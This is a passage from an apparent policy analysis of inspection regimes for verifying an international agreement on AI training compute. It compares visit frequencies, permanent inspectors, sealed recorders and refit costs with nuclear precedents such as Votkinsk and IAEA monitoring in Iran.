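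All these percentages are too favourable to the inspectorate. A host that gets two hours' notice, as in the ABACC inspections, can save the half-trained model, stop the run and resume after the inspectors leave. The host loses a few days of computing but leaves nothing for them to find.

Repeated inspections help only if inspectors also come outside office hours. Suppose a host trains for seven hours every night for a year. Visits during office hours would never catch it. A visit at a random time of day or night has a 7 in 24 chance of falling within the training hours, so 12 such visits have a 98% chance of catching the host at least once, provided the inspectors get in immediately.

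Inspectors can visit less often when the evidence lasts. If the host removes a rack of chips and can't put them back unnoticed, inspectors who check every rack once a month will find the gap after 15 days on average. If they instead open a random tenth of the racks at each monthly visit, they have a 10% chance of finding one empty rack on the first visit and a 72% chance within a year. If they miss a seven-hour run, however, they can't catch it later, because it will be over before the next visit.

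A sealed recorder reduces the inspection time needed because it preserves evidence of the run after the run ends. Two inspectors could then spend one day at each site every three months collecting the recordings, which would take only 800 person-days on site a year. The inspectorate would still learn of the run, though up to three months late.

### When is it cheaper to stay?

Arms control has a precedent for stationing inspectors at a site continuously. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets to Magna in Utah. The Votkinsk plant had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a similar-looking stage, so the Americans had to check what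 left the plant.

Keeping a full team of 30 at a single plant takes 10,950 person-days a year, about three-quarters of the IAEA's current field effort. The parties could accept this because each had only one such plant to watch. The United States continued monitoring Votkinsk under the START treaty until 2009. New START, which followed in 2011, replaced permanent monitoring with up to 18 short inspections a year.

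Inspecting a data centre could take fewer people. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock, in three shifts, would take 2,190 person-days a year at each site. If each inspector worked 220 days a year, 100 sites would need about 1,000 inspectors.

The table compares this with the other options. It adds two travel days to each visit and uses the IAEA's average of €10,000 a day. For permanent inspectors, it uses the equivalent average of about €500,000 a year per inspector.

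| Arrangement for 100 sites | Person-days on site | Calendar days with travel | Inspectors | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people collect recordings, one day every quarter | 800 | 2,400 | 45 | €24 million a year |
| Four people inspect for three days every quarter | 4,800 | 8,000 | 150 | €80 million a year |
| The same, every month | 14,400 | 24,000 | 450 | €240 million a year |
| The same, every week | 62,400 | 104,000 | 1,900 | €1 billion a year |
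| Two people always on duty | 219,000 | Little travel | 1,000 | €500 million a year |
| One refit visit by four people for five days | 2,000 | 2,800 | 50 | €28 million once, plus equipment |

If visits are more frequent than about every two weeks, stationing inspectors at the site permanently takes fewer staff than sending visiting teams, because visiting inspectors spend so much of their year on travel and office work. The comparison is rough, because permanent inspectors also need support at headquarters, and the two people on duty would do a different job from a visiting team of four.

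Permanent inspectors could read meters directly, respond to a door alarm within minutes and guard the room where a network tap's fibre ends. They could report home using secret keys they brought with them. But they can't see what a chip is computing, so they would still need the instruments.

Watching the exits would also be more intrusive than it was at Votkinsk. Inspectors there could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile stage. An AI chip fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a data centre would have to search people as well as lorries. The inspectorate would also need to rotate its inspectors, because those who live beside a plant for years get to know its staff, which gives the host more opportunities to recruit them.

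### Costs beyond wages

Relying on monthly visits would delay detection. A host that takes 1,000 chips would have an average of 15 days to use them elsewhere before the next visit, about half the time it needs to reach 10^24 operations. A host that takes 10,000 chips needs three days, so monthly visits are fast enough only for fairly small thefts.

Monthly visits by four people would mean 4,800 entries a year to buildings that companies guard closely. An inspector walking down an aisle can see the layout, the cooling system and the make of every machine, whereas a power meter sends out only one number at a time. The host will want an escort for each pair of inspectors, which would take its staff at least 7,200 person-days a year. It may also want to cover sensitive equipment, but any cover could be used to hide something from the inspectors.

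More in-person inspection could lead to more disputes over access, because the host could delay or refuse any of the 1,200 visits a year. The host may even have a genuine reason. The United States and Russia, for example, stopped their New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them.

Visits also become unreliable in wartime, when remote readings can be most valuable. In Ukraine, the IAEA used unattended instruments, cameras and seals to maintain continuity of knowledge at places its inspectors had trouble reaching. The agency reports that such systems were available more than 99.9% of the time across all its sites. An inspectorate that replaced remote readings with visits would lose this source of information when its inspectors couldn't reach a site.

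### What happens when the record breaks?

Iran is a clear recent case of inspectors losing their record of what a country has built. In February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, including the extra monitoring, and in 2022 it removed IAEA cameras. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made and how many it now had, and could not restore that knowledge. Inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they can't tell from that how many others its workshops made while unmonitored.

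The second break came on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear sites. The agency stopped its verification work in Iran as the attacks began (IAEA, 2025). The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). That month the agency stopped its remaining field verification in Iran because of renewed fighting. By June 2026 inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, according to the director general's statement to the board (2026).

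Before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. A year later, it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA also could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

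Enriched uranium lasts, so inspectors may be able to recover this part of the record. An interim accord between the United States and Iran in June 2026 raised the prospect of their return, although an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that they would first check whether the IAEA's seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Even after about a year without access to the material, an intact seal could save them a great deal of measuring.

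For an AI inspectorate, the chips would be like the uranium, and the lost power readings like the centrifuge production. The inspectorate would be worse off in one respect than the IAEA, which knows when its inspectors last checked each Iranian site and when the cameras stopped. Forged readings keep arriving, so an inspectorate that discovers the forgery may not know when it began. It would have to go back to the last in-person inspection of each site.

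The recount itself would be manageable. At a site with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, two inspectors working together would need about 308 hours if they spent a minute reading each server's label and then 20 minutes opening each of 300 random servers to look for dummies. That is 77 person-days for the site, or 7,700 for 100 sites.

Timing is the harder problem, because if one team counts the sites in turn, the host can move chips from a hall the team has counted to one it hasn't reached. Counting all 100 sites at once would take 400 inspectors about four working weeks. A smaller inspectorate would have to seal each hall after counting it, and the seals would get in the way of repairs.

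### How do these costs compare with a refit?

If the devices can accept a new secret key loaded by hand, two pairs of inspectors could update 300 devices in about five days, at 15 minutes per device. Doing this at 100 sites would cost roughly €28 million, about as much as six weeks of the monthly visits it would replace.

New hardware would cost more. The IAEA has about 55,600 pieces of equipment that cost it over €259 million, an average of nearly €4,700 each. At that price, 30,000 new devices would cost about €140 million, and the whole refit about €168 million. The refit would still pay for itself in under nine months if it made the monthly visits unnecessary. Compared with quarterly visits to collect recordings, it would take seven years to pay for itself, and its main benefit would be earlier warning. Inspectors would still have to return occasionally to change batteries and check housings.

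All these sums are small compared with the value of the data centres. The draft agreement implies a price of about $31,000 per H100, so 100 sites with 100,000 chips each would hold about $310 billion worth of chips. Monthly visits would cost €24 per chip each year, which is less than 0.1% of the chips' value. If the sites had only 10,000 chips each, the visits would cost just under 1% of that value.

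Governments may still not pay. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) reports that the United States and China together owe about 45% of the IAEA's annual budget and that both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026, the director general warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) discussed reports that the US had limited funding for two such agencies.

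The same two states would probably host many of the data centres under an AI agreement, so either could weaken the inspections of its own sites by paying late. An agreement could reduce this risk by charging operators for each chip in advance. It could also set aside money for one refit from the start, so that the inspectorate wouldn't have to ask the hosts for it after the readings were in doubt.
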